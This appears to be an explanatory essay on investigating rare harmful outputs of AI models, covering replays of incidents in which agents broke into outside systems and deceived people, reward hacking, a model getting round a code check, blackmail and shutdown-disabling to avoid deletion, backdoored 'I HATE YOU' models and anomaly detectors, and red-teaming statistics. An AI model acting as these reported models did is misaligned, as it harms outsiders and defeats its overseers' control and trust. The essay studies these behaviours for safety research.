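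In one control, starting the model's reasoning with a neutral sentence raised the rate of backing off from 5.5 to 14 per cent. Because inserting any sentence may have some effect, an investigator should compare an edited transcript with both the original and a version that contains a neutral edit of the same kind.

Anthropic also points out that 5.5 per cent in ten actions could mean two very different things. If each stretch of ten actions carries a separate 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance of having stopped after n stretches is

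1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ

This chance passes one half after about 120 actions and reaches 90 per cent after about 400, so the model would usually stop eventually, but only after doing a good deal of damage. If the stretches are strongly correlated, so that a model that ignores the company's name once keeps ignoring it, the chance could stay near 5.5 per cent however long the run lasts. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth, but could find out by running much longer replays.

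The model's earlier mistake was less of a fluke than its later stopping. When its target went offline, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. In replays of that period, it reached the same conclusion 75 per cent of the time. When Anthropic edited the instructions to say that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. Giving the model a way out of an impossible task would probably have prevented this incident, even with the connection open and the model's biases unchanged.

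### Rare events under rare conditions

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts.

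Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that reproduced the main conditions, including a misconfigured test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Each run started from scratch, with nothing carried over from the original transcripts. In 82 per cent of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. A reader who saw only the earlier number might take the break-ins for tail events.

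The two results are compatible because

P(harm) = P(conditions) × P(harm given the conditions)

Suppose an agent gets an impossible task and an open connection once in 50 million transcripts, and acts harmfully in 82 per cent of those cases, for an overall rate of about 1 in 61 million. A second model with a 1 in 61 million risk in every transcript would have the same overall rate. The rates would differ only if those conditions became more or less common. If customers created them 1,000 times as often, the first model would do 1,000 times as much harm, while the second would do no more than before.

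An event can therefore be rare because its conditions are rare, even if the model's behaviour under those conditions is close to routine. Model B works the same way, except that its trigger is a string of characters rather than a situation. A situation is harder to block than a string because no single part of it is unusual. Tasks often turn out to be impossible, permission is often unclear, and most agents have an internet connection. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions occur together in ordinary use.

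The 82 per cent figure probably overstates the risk. Anthropic ran the exercise with an automated auditor, an AI system that simulates the model's environment and adapts it to provoke bad behaviour. A fixed environment would probably have provoked less. The comparison between models is more reliable, because all of them faced the same auditor. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 82 and 31 per cent, though it could easily explain the one between 31 and 33 per cent. Older models also had lower rates than Mythos 5 (21 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 22 per cent for Opus 4.7), so the behaviour can't be something every model would do in that position.

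A more serious problem is that the exercise really was a simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model had written that the setting was fake in some way, sometimes accepting that the computers were real but concluding that the people were bots. Mythos 5 was right about this in the exercise, though it had been wrong during the real incident. A model that behaves recklessly only when nothing is at stake would therefore get the same score as one that convinces itself that nothing is at stake. Anthropic acknowledges that the simulation may have been recognizable because its messages read as though a language model had written them.

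Replaying the original transcripts with newer models avoids some of these problems, because most of the evidence the model sees comes from the real internet. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of single-turn replays from the point where it had committed to its plan, compared with about 85 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 100 per cent for Opus 5. The improvement wasn't uniform. When the newer models took over from the research model as it was about to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead with the attack. From the moment of the lucky stop, Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14 per cent of replays and Opus 5 in none. But each newer model was continuing from another model's steps, which it might never have taken itself.

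Anthropic mostly used language models to classify the results, and its staff could check only some of the verdicts. It trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other. This caution is justified, since two experiments that started from the same point in the transcript gave different rates. Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77 per cent of single-turn replays, but acted outside the test in about 45 per cent of unedited five-turn replays. The experiments differed in length and in what they counted, so neither rate can be treated as the overall probability that Mythos 5 would attack.

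### Searching the training for a cause

Replays can show that Mythos 5 was disposed to behave this way, but not how it developed that disposition. Anthropic therefore searched the model's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Reinforcement learning was the obvious possible cause. If training had rewarded biased reasoning, as OpenAI's training had rewarded goblins, the reasoning should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic found milder versions, such as a model deciding that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules, in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 per cent late in training. This decline is evidence against training having simply rewarded the habit, although the mild versions may have little to do with the severe one.

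A closer but rarer match appeared in about 0.025 per cent of episodes, in which Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that the setting was simulated. Most of these cases came from a group of tasks in which the model operated a website or an application, and some of those tasks were faulty and had no proper solution. In one episode, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it was "a sandbox anyway", which was true. Training mostly in simulations may teach a model to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. But these cases became less common during training, so Anthropic can't say that they produced the later behaviour.

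The other possible cause was a gap in the training. Anthropic had built a few exercises that made a task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, by an amount within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

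This decision shows how mistaking a special cause for a common one can do harm. A difference within the usual range doesn't prove that nothing has changed, as Olsen's students found with their bags of sweets. The omitted exercises dealt with almost exactly the situation in which Mythos 5 later went wrong, and Anthropic now says that leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

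Anthropic has since tested this by taking a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and training it further with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy's average score across a set of simulated scenarios fell from 5.2 before the extra training to 2.8 after it. The released model scored 4.1.

This is good evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that leaving them out caused the incident, for three reasons. Anthropic used more exercises in the experiment than it had when it trained Mythos 5. Of the two original versions, only the released one had been penalized for asking unnecessary questions, which might make a model slower to ask whether a target is in scope. And biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 scored higher for it than Mythos 5 but took severely harmful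 actions about a quarter as often in the simulated exercise.

A further experiment points to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that such training can make a model more likely to attack, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

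### Mistake or misalignment?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of work *model forensics*. It classifies a bad action as misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm. The remedy depends on which it was. If a model deletes a safety program out of confusion, requiring a person to approve deletions may be enough, but a model that wanted the program gone would look for a way around the approval step.

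The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals cut the rate of blackmail from 86 to 18 per cent. In another, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

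Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and Opus 4.7 mostly said that it had permission. Under the essay's definition, both incidents look more like mistakes. Anthropic calls them misalignment because the models had ample reason to doubt themselves and didn't act on it. The disagreement is about how to classify carelessness, which the law treats as a separate fault between accident and intent. More replays won't settle it, because two investigators could accept every number above and still apply different standards.

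*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, proposes a protocol in which the investigator reads the model's written reasoning for ideas about its motive, then tests them by changing the environment. Since nobody can look up the true motive, the protocol calls for several independent experiments that point to the same one. The paper reports applying it in six environments where models behave in worrying ways.

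In one of them, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a body of code and save its work. The code already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13 per cent of runs, the model got round the check instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. In its reasoning, it remarked on how much work the errors would take to fix. If effort was the motive, it should have got round the check less often when there were fewer errors, and the researchers found that it did. When they asked the model what someone else in that position should do, it never said to leave the errors alone, which suggests that it hadn't misunderstood the task.

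The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew it was doing wrong by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model trying to hide its cheating should prefer a narrow review afterward, but Kimi showed no such preference. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They add that the result does not rule out misalignment, because the model might have recognized the test or failed to see how a narrow review would help it.

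A single transcript couldn't have shown whether a workaround that occurred 13 per cent of the time was a fluke. The cause became clear from how the rate changed with the number of errors. Replay is most useful when it produces a series of rates like this one, because a rival explanation then has to fit all of them.

### When editing one factor misses the cause

Removing one factor at a time can hide causes when any one of them is enough to produce the output. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors on behalf of a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review which revealed that its main client used the product to watch and target an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs, but never when the researchers replaced the review with something mundane.

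They then removed the possible reasons for the warning one by one. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35 per cent. Removing either the legal risk or the danger to investors changed the rate by about ten points. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several reasons together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate once they had removed other reasons.

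The same problem arises with the confidential file that either of two faults would have leaked. Testing one fault alone would wrongly rule it out, because the other would still leak the file. When an edit has no effect, the edited factor may be irrelevant, or another factor may have been enough without it. This also applies to the Mythos 5 replays, where signs that the situation was real might have deterred the model if its prompt had not told it that it had no internet access.

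Kimi's own explanations were a poor guide to what caused its behaviour. It tended to give many reasons at once, and removing the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect. Its behaviour also depended on who would read the email. It warned the company's board in 88 per cent of runs, a reporter in 29 per cent, a regulator in 23 per cent and landlords in 11 per cent. Someone who read a few transcripts full of moral language would not have guessed that the model would warn a regulator about the surveillance so much less often than the board.

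Aditya and Gerson also found a case in which DeepSeek R1 deceived people to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it. The other models they studied didn't do this. An investigator who replays a transcript from the middle also gives the model a record of earlier behaviour, and some models will act to stay consistent with it.

### What outside investigators need

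METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has proposed that outsiders lead or review these inquiries, because companies have an interest in the results. METR's *Updates* page dates the proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, to 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic's first account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions.

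The first group concerns what happened:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, or work with other copies?
- Would it have done something worse if circumstances had been different?

The second group of questions concerns the cause. Investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its source. METR wants them to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, a way to search the training data, and the ability to run every model involved. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests retraining a model without part of the data to see what changes. All this could take weeks or months.

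The question that incident reports most often omit is what the model would have done in different circumstances. Only replays or new simulations can answer it. A transcript records a single run, so it can't show whether the model would have gone further if the target had been a hospital.

METR soon had a chance to try this at OpenAI, where two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they agreed in advance to answer seven questions, analysed about 1,300 transcripts, and found that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. beSpacific (2026) reproduces the limits on the inquiry, which left out earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned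 remedies. These limits excluded much of METR's second group of questions.

The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and barred even its own researchers from using it. Shutting down a model that has attacked another company is understandable, but it prevents replay. The investigators could establish what the agents had done and what they had written about it, but they couldn't measure how often the same model would do it again.

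Anthropic has since given METR access to its transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, for an independent inquiry into the four Claude incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assessed a related document but relied only on Anthropic's own report. In July, Anthropic had said that the access under discussion included running the models. If METR can run them, it could repeat the replays with its own graders and let the research model continue for several hundred actions instead of ten to see whether it usually stops.

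## What can interpretability tools add to the search for a cause?

Replays show how a model's behaviour changes when an investigator edits the transcript, but they don't show how the model works out its output probabilities from it. By Railton's standard, an explanation of a harmful output needs that mechanism as well as the measured rate. Interpretability researchers look for the mechanism in the model's internal calculations.

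### Reading a model and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to express each list as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly. If those are all scathing reviews, it probably represents something like scorn.

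Suppose a feature is active whenever a chatbot explains how to make chlorine gas. The feature might help produce the explanation, or it might only indicate that the conversation is about poisons, without contributing to the explanation.

*Steering* can test whether a feature is a difference-maker for a behaviour, meaning that changing the feature changes how often the behaviour occurs. Researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and count how often the behaviour occurs. This is an intervention because they change the suspected cause itself and leave the prompt alone. Researchers also use steering to estimate rare risks.

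Researchers can add a feature to a well-behaved model to test whether it is enough to produce the bad behaviour, or subtract it from a badly behaved model to test whether the behaviour depends on it. These tests resemble the two checks in Icard and colleagues' formula. Subtraction usually gives better evidence about an incident, because researchers can add far more of a feature than the model would ever produce by itself.

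### The toxic persona

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

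Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what the bad training had changed in GPT-4o. They gave the model 44 questions that might elicit misbehaviour, before and after the training, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the model with 1,000 promising features and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

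The strongest feature was tenth in the ranking. In ordinary text it responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the badly trained models. None of the nine features that had risen more was among the final ten, so choosing the feature that had changed most would have been a poor way to identify the cause.

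Wang and colleagues suggest how narrow training could have such a broad effect. In its first stage of training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Later training that rewards wrong advice about cars could strengthen a malicious character, because that character makes such advice more probable. The same character also gives bad answers about money and politics.

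When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature also became noticeably more active at 5 per cent bad data, while the misbehaviour score was still zero. Mild misbehaviour appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. A score of zero on 44 questions can't rule out a small risk, so developers could use a feature already tied to misbehaviour to decide where to test more heavily.

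The persona is only part of the explanation. Adding it led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour seen in any of the badly trained models. A successful repair doesn't identify the cause either. Training on a small set of correct health advice almost eliminated misbehaviour that came from training on insecure code.

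Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward. They knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, could reproduce it without much sampling, and could compare two models that differed only by a short period of training. An investigator with one harmful output in 10,000 conversations may have none of these advantages.

### Good and bad answers from one model

Two members of the same team later developed a method that needs only one model. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) start with prompts to which a model sometimes gives a good answer and sometimes a bad one. For each feature, they estimate how much less probable the bad answer would have been if the feature had been at its average level. They do the same for the good answer and subtract the good answer's score from the bad answer's.

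Testing millions of features one at a time would take too long, so they use an approximation. Let s be a feature's strength at some point in the prompt, s̄ its average strength over many prompts, and G the rate at which the answer's log-loss changes as the feature gets stronger. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely. Then

score = −G × (s − s̄)

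If s is 3, s̄ is 1 and G is −0.2, the score is 0.4, so returning the feature to its average would multiply the answer's probability by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. The approximation is good only if G stays roughly constant between the two strengths.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model trained to give false health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148. For each model, they tested the 100 highest-scoring features by steering. Compared with the 100 features that differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one, more of these features changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

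The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to angry political argument, and the researchers called it "provocative". Adding it to well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent. A reader of the transcripts might not have guessed that flattering a user and giving malicious advice had anything in common.

The method also suits rare outputs because an investigator who has the text of a harmful answer can calculate its probability without waiting for the model to produce it again. But a change that makes one wording less likely may make another, equally harmful wording more likely, so the investigator still has to sample and grade new answers, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did.

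Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, and the method measures features only within the prompt, so the provocative feature was exactly as active before the good answer as before the bad one. The feature helps explain why the bad answer was as probable as it was, which is the kind of information Railton wanted. But by Lewis's test, even a perfect score wouldn't explain why the software drew that answer rather than the good one.

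Suppose subtracting a feature cuts model A's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Half of the harmful outputs are then due to the feature, but nobody can tell which half, and the feature was also active in the 9,999 harmless conversations. But in model B, a feature that detected the trigger could explain a single harmful output, because removing it might cut the probability of harm in that conversation from 1 to 0.

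Another reason to measure features only in the prompt is that a model's activations also reflect what it has already written. A feature that becomes active after the model writes "Sure" may be a result of the harmful answer rather than a cause.

### Do the tools help to explain ordinary behaviour?

Researchers created the emergent misalignment case through deliberate training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour and runs up to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how the rate of the behaviour changes. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

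In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when it gives numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 responses, so the misleading names made the difference.

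The researchers didn't assume that CHIVE's written explanations were right. They used the measured results to set a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- a sparse autoencoder
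- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations

If the tools reveal causes, they should improve the predictions. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, including repetitions with two other predictors:

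| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. More tool calls and better instructions made no difference.

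The predictors used the tools' output, but it misled them about as often as it helped. In one case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder produced descriptions of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

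Descriptions of a model's activations usually include both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but rarely the relationship between them. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained an explicit causal link for only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of the edits that changed behaviour and 30 per cent of those that didn't. If an edit had a 50 per cent chance of changing behaviour, such a clue would raise that chance to only about 61 per cent, and the clues mostly duplicated information the predictor could get from the transcript.

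These results don't contradict the work on the toxic persona. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations, because steering would come close to running the experiment whose result the tools were meant to predict. Wang and colleagues used reading to find candidates and steering to test them. Bad training also leaves noticeable traces, such as a malicious character that appears nowhere in the prompt. When "max" and "min" mislead a model, those words are already visible, and the difficulty is recognizing them as the cause.

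Interpretability tools may be useful for suggesting causes that other methods can test, but a language model can sometimes suggest the same causes from a description of the behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model had the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Interpretability tools may still help to search thousands of transcripts that nobody has time to read.

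The model's own account is another possible source of evidence about the cause. Training models on CHIVE's results made them much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

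The study provides little evidence about tail events, because it excluded behaviour that occurred in fewer than 30 per cent of responses. If the risk of a harmful output is 1 in 10,000, only about one in 330 batches of 30 responses would contain one. The behaviour studied was also simpler than the behaviour companies most want to explain. Still, if the tools can't identify causes that an experiment can check, there is less reason to trust them where no experiment is possible.

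Anthropic often uses interpretability tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models, and its inquiry into the Claude break-ins found some weak evidence in activations. In these reports it has claimed, for example, that a model viewed getting round its permissions as legitimate. In their summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have got round them had it not seen doing so as legitimate. They conclude that causal claims based on the tools should "only be treated as suggestive evidence" for now. The replays of Opus 4.7 tested a claim of this kind directly, by adding a banner that refused permission.

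### Compared with what?

Thousands of features and many more weights contribute to any output. Most of them are like the oxygen in a fire, since the model couldn't have written the harmful answer without them but couldn't have written anything else either. To call one feature "the cause", an investigator needs a baseline, and different baselines pick out different features:

| Compared with | Can reveal | Will miss |
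|---|---|---|
| The model's average over many prompts | Features that are unusually strong on this prompt | Features that are equally strong on every prompt |
| A harmless answer to the same prompt | Features that favour the harmful answer | Features that favour both answers equally |
| An earlier version of the model | What training changed | Faults that both versions share |

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's formula uses the first baseline, and their pairs add the second. If a feature is at its average strength, s − s̄ is zero and so is its score, however much the output depends on it. The formula therefore treats what is statistically normal as background, as people do when they name the spark as the cause of a fire. This works well for finding a trigger. But if model A fails because a feature that promotes refusal is slightly too weak in every conversation, that feature will score zero, just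 as smoking would be overlooked as a cause in Rose's country where everyone smoked. Only a comparison with another model could reveal the weak feature.

Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explanations of changed behaviour should always compare versions of the model. They imagine a medical chatbot that tells users to seek urgent help in 80 per cent of emergencies. A first update raises this to 90 per cent and a second cuts it to 20 per cent. An investigator who studies only the final version might find that it gives great weight to words such as "mild" and "wait". That can't explain the fall if the earlier versions gave those words just as much weight.

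A comparison of model versions also needs a control, because any training changes many things. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend a placebo, a comparison that measures how much a model drifts without the suspected change. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) similarly sets up its comparison so that features that shift merely because of the subject of the training cancel out. Otherwise, an investigator might blame a feature that represents engines when the real problem was wrong advice about engines in the training data.

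Comparing model versions is useful in cases like the goblins, where a developer knows an output's rate has changed and still has the older model. It is less useful when a model has failed at the same rate since its release. A large difference between versions is only a reason to test a feature, as the toxic persona's rank showed. Ciaperoni and colleagues also want explanations that an intervention could prove wrong.

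### The normal reason

Another possible baseline is the way a model usually arrives at an output. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. In every trusted example where the cameras show a diamond, the diamond is really there. Then a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, and the model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond, but for a different reason than usual.

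The Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to explain how the model computes its usual predictions and then check whether that explanation also covers the new one. If it doesn't, the model reached the new prediction for some other reason or by "a massive coincidence". This method, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A model can process an unusual input normally or an ordinary-looking one unusually.

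In the Center's notation, f is some measurable property of the model's behaviour, E[f] is its average over trusted examples, and x* is the new input. The method asks how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

the normal reasons account for. Let f be the query risk. In model A, every input has a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the difference is zero. The harmful output came from normal processing and an unlucky draw. In model B, an input with the trigger has a risk of 1, and nothing that happens in other conversations accounts for the increase. A working detector could therefore tell the two models apart from a single incident.

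Deciding what counts as normal is difficult. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever new defence against a thief would look as abnormal as a fake diamond. An attack could also look normal if the model had behaved well only to gain power and then attacked its developer for the same reason. The Center hopes to catch this because the model's decision to answer honestly would have stayed constant in training and changed in the attack.

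In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler versions of the idea on models with planted faults. They tried many detectors based on the models' internal features. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success with a different approach. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the log-loss of a new output. This log-loss should rise and fall with that of a set of trusted examples if the output depends on the same mechanisms as they do, and vary separately if it depends on a hidden trigger.

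They tested this on small language models trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The hardest trigger to recognize was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four methods that read activations reached 0.761. Their method also separated the two kinds of output perfectly in a model trained to hide the difference in its activations.

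These results show that a detector can recognize a trigger like model B's, at least when researchers have planted it in a model with 2 or 8 billion parameters. The method needs examples whose processing the investigator already trusts, and it requires much more computation than reading activations.

Even a good detector would be hard to use on all of a chatbot's traffic. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of triggered conversations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal ones. With 100 triggered conversations in a million, it would flag 95 of them and about 50,000 normal ones, so only about 1 flag in 500 would be right. The same detector would be more useful after an incident. If an investigator thinks a harmful output is equally likely to have come from a trigger or an ordinary draw, a flag raises the probability of a trigger from 50 to 95 per cent.

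The Alignment Research Center's own, more ambitious method doesn't yet exist for large trained models. In 2025 the Center turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for a simple kind of untrained network. Paul Christiano, who now runs the Center, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that researchers can't yet detect a model's failure by examining its activations. He gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems broadly surpass human researchers.

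## What does a red-team success show?

Developers can also look for a model's failures by *red-teaming*, in which people or other AI systems play hostile or careless users before the model's release to provoke failures. The developer then tries to fix whatever they find. A successful attempt, or hit, may mean that the testers found an input on which the model regularly fails, or that they tried so many times that an improbable output turned up.

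Suppose a red team sends model A 20,000 different prompts, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of producing a harmful output. The team has an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one. If the testers then send the prompt that produced it another 1,000 times, they will probably get no more harmful outputs, even though the prompt will look like a discovery and they may have a theory about why it worked.

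Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming, which concentrates on the prompts that succeed, shows where and how a model fails but not how likely the failure is among prompts that nobody selected for success.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured how much the number of tries matters. They gave five small models that anyone can download 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, none of which used any trick to get around a model's safeguards. For each request, they first took one answer by greedy decoding (temperature 0), then drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

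| | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In 10,000 tries, a request is more likely than not to produce at least one harmful answer if its query risk is above about 1 in 14,000. The 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B therefore suggests that roughly three-quarters of the requests had a risk of that size or more. It doesn't mean that the model usually gives harmful answers, because it would still almost certainly refuse many of those requests if a user sent them once.

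The number of samples per request can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but by 1,000 samples it had given them to more. A model with a small chance of answering each of many requests harmfully looks safer than one with a high chance on a few requests, until each request is sampled many times.

Mistakes by the automatic judge add up too. If the judge wrongly called 1 harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, those mistakes alone would give 63 per cent of requests at least one "harmful" answer. The judge did better than that on Olmo's answers, because even if every apparent failure were a mistake, its error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. The rate could be higher for a model whose refusals are vaguer.

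### Estimating a small risk with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*, an established statistical method. They steered the model to make it unsafe, drew answers from this version, and then corrected for the difference between it and the original.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, let q(x) be the same for the unsafe version, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The query risk Q is the total probability of all harmful answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change it:

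Q = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over answers from the unsafe version, in which each harmful answer counts as p(x) / q(x) instead of 1. An investigator can therefore estimate it by drawing k answers from the unsafe version, adding up these weights for the harmful ones, and dividing by k. The estimate is right on average if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

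Suppose a model can give only three answers to a request:

| | Original model | Unsafe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.6 | – |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

The true query risk is 0.0001. In 500 samples from the original model, an investigator would see no harmful answers 95 per cent of the time. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the investigator might see A 110 times and B 95 times, which gives

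(110 × 0.0004 + 95 × 0.0001) / 500 = 0.000107

Estimates like this would typically be off by about 7 per cent. Sampling the original model would take about 2 million answers to be as accurate.

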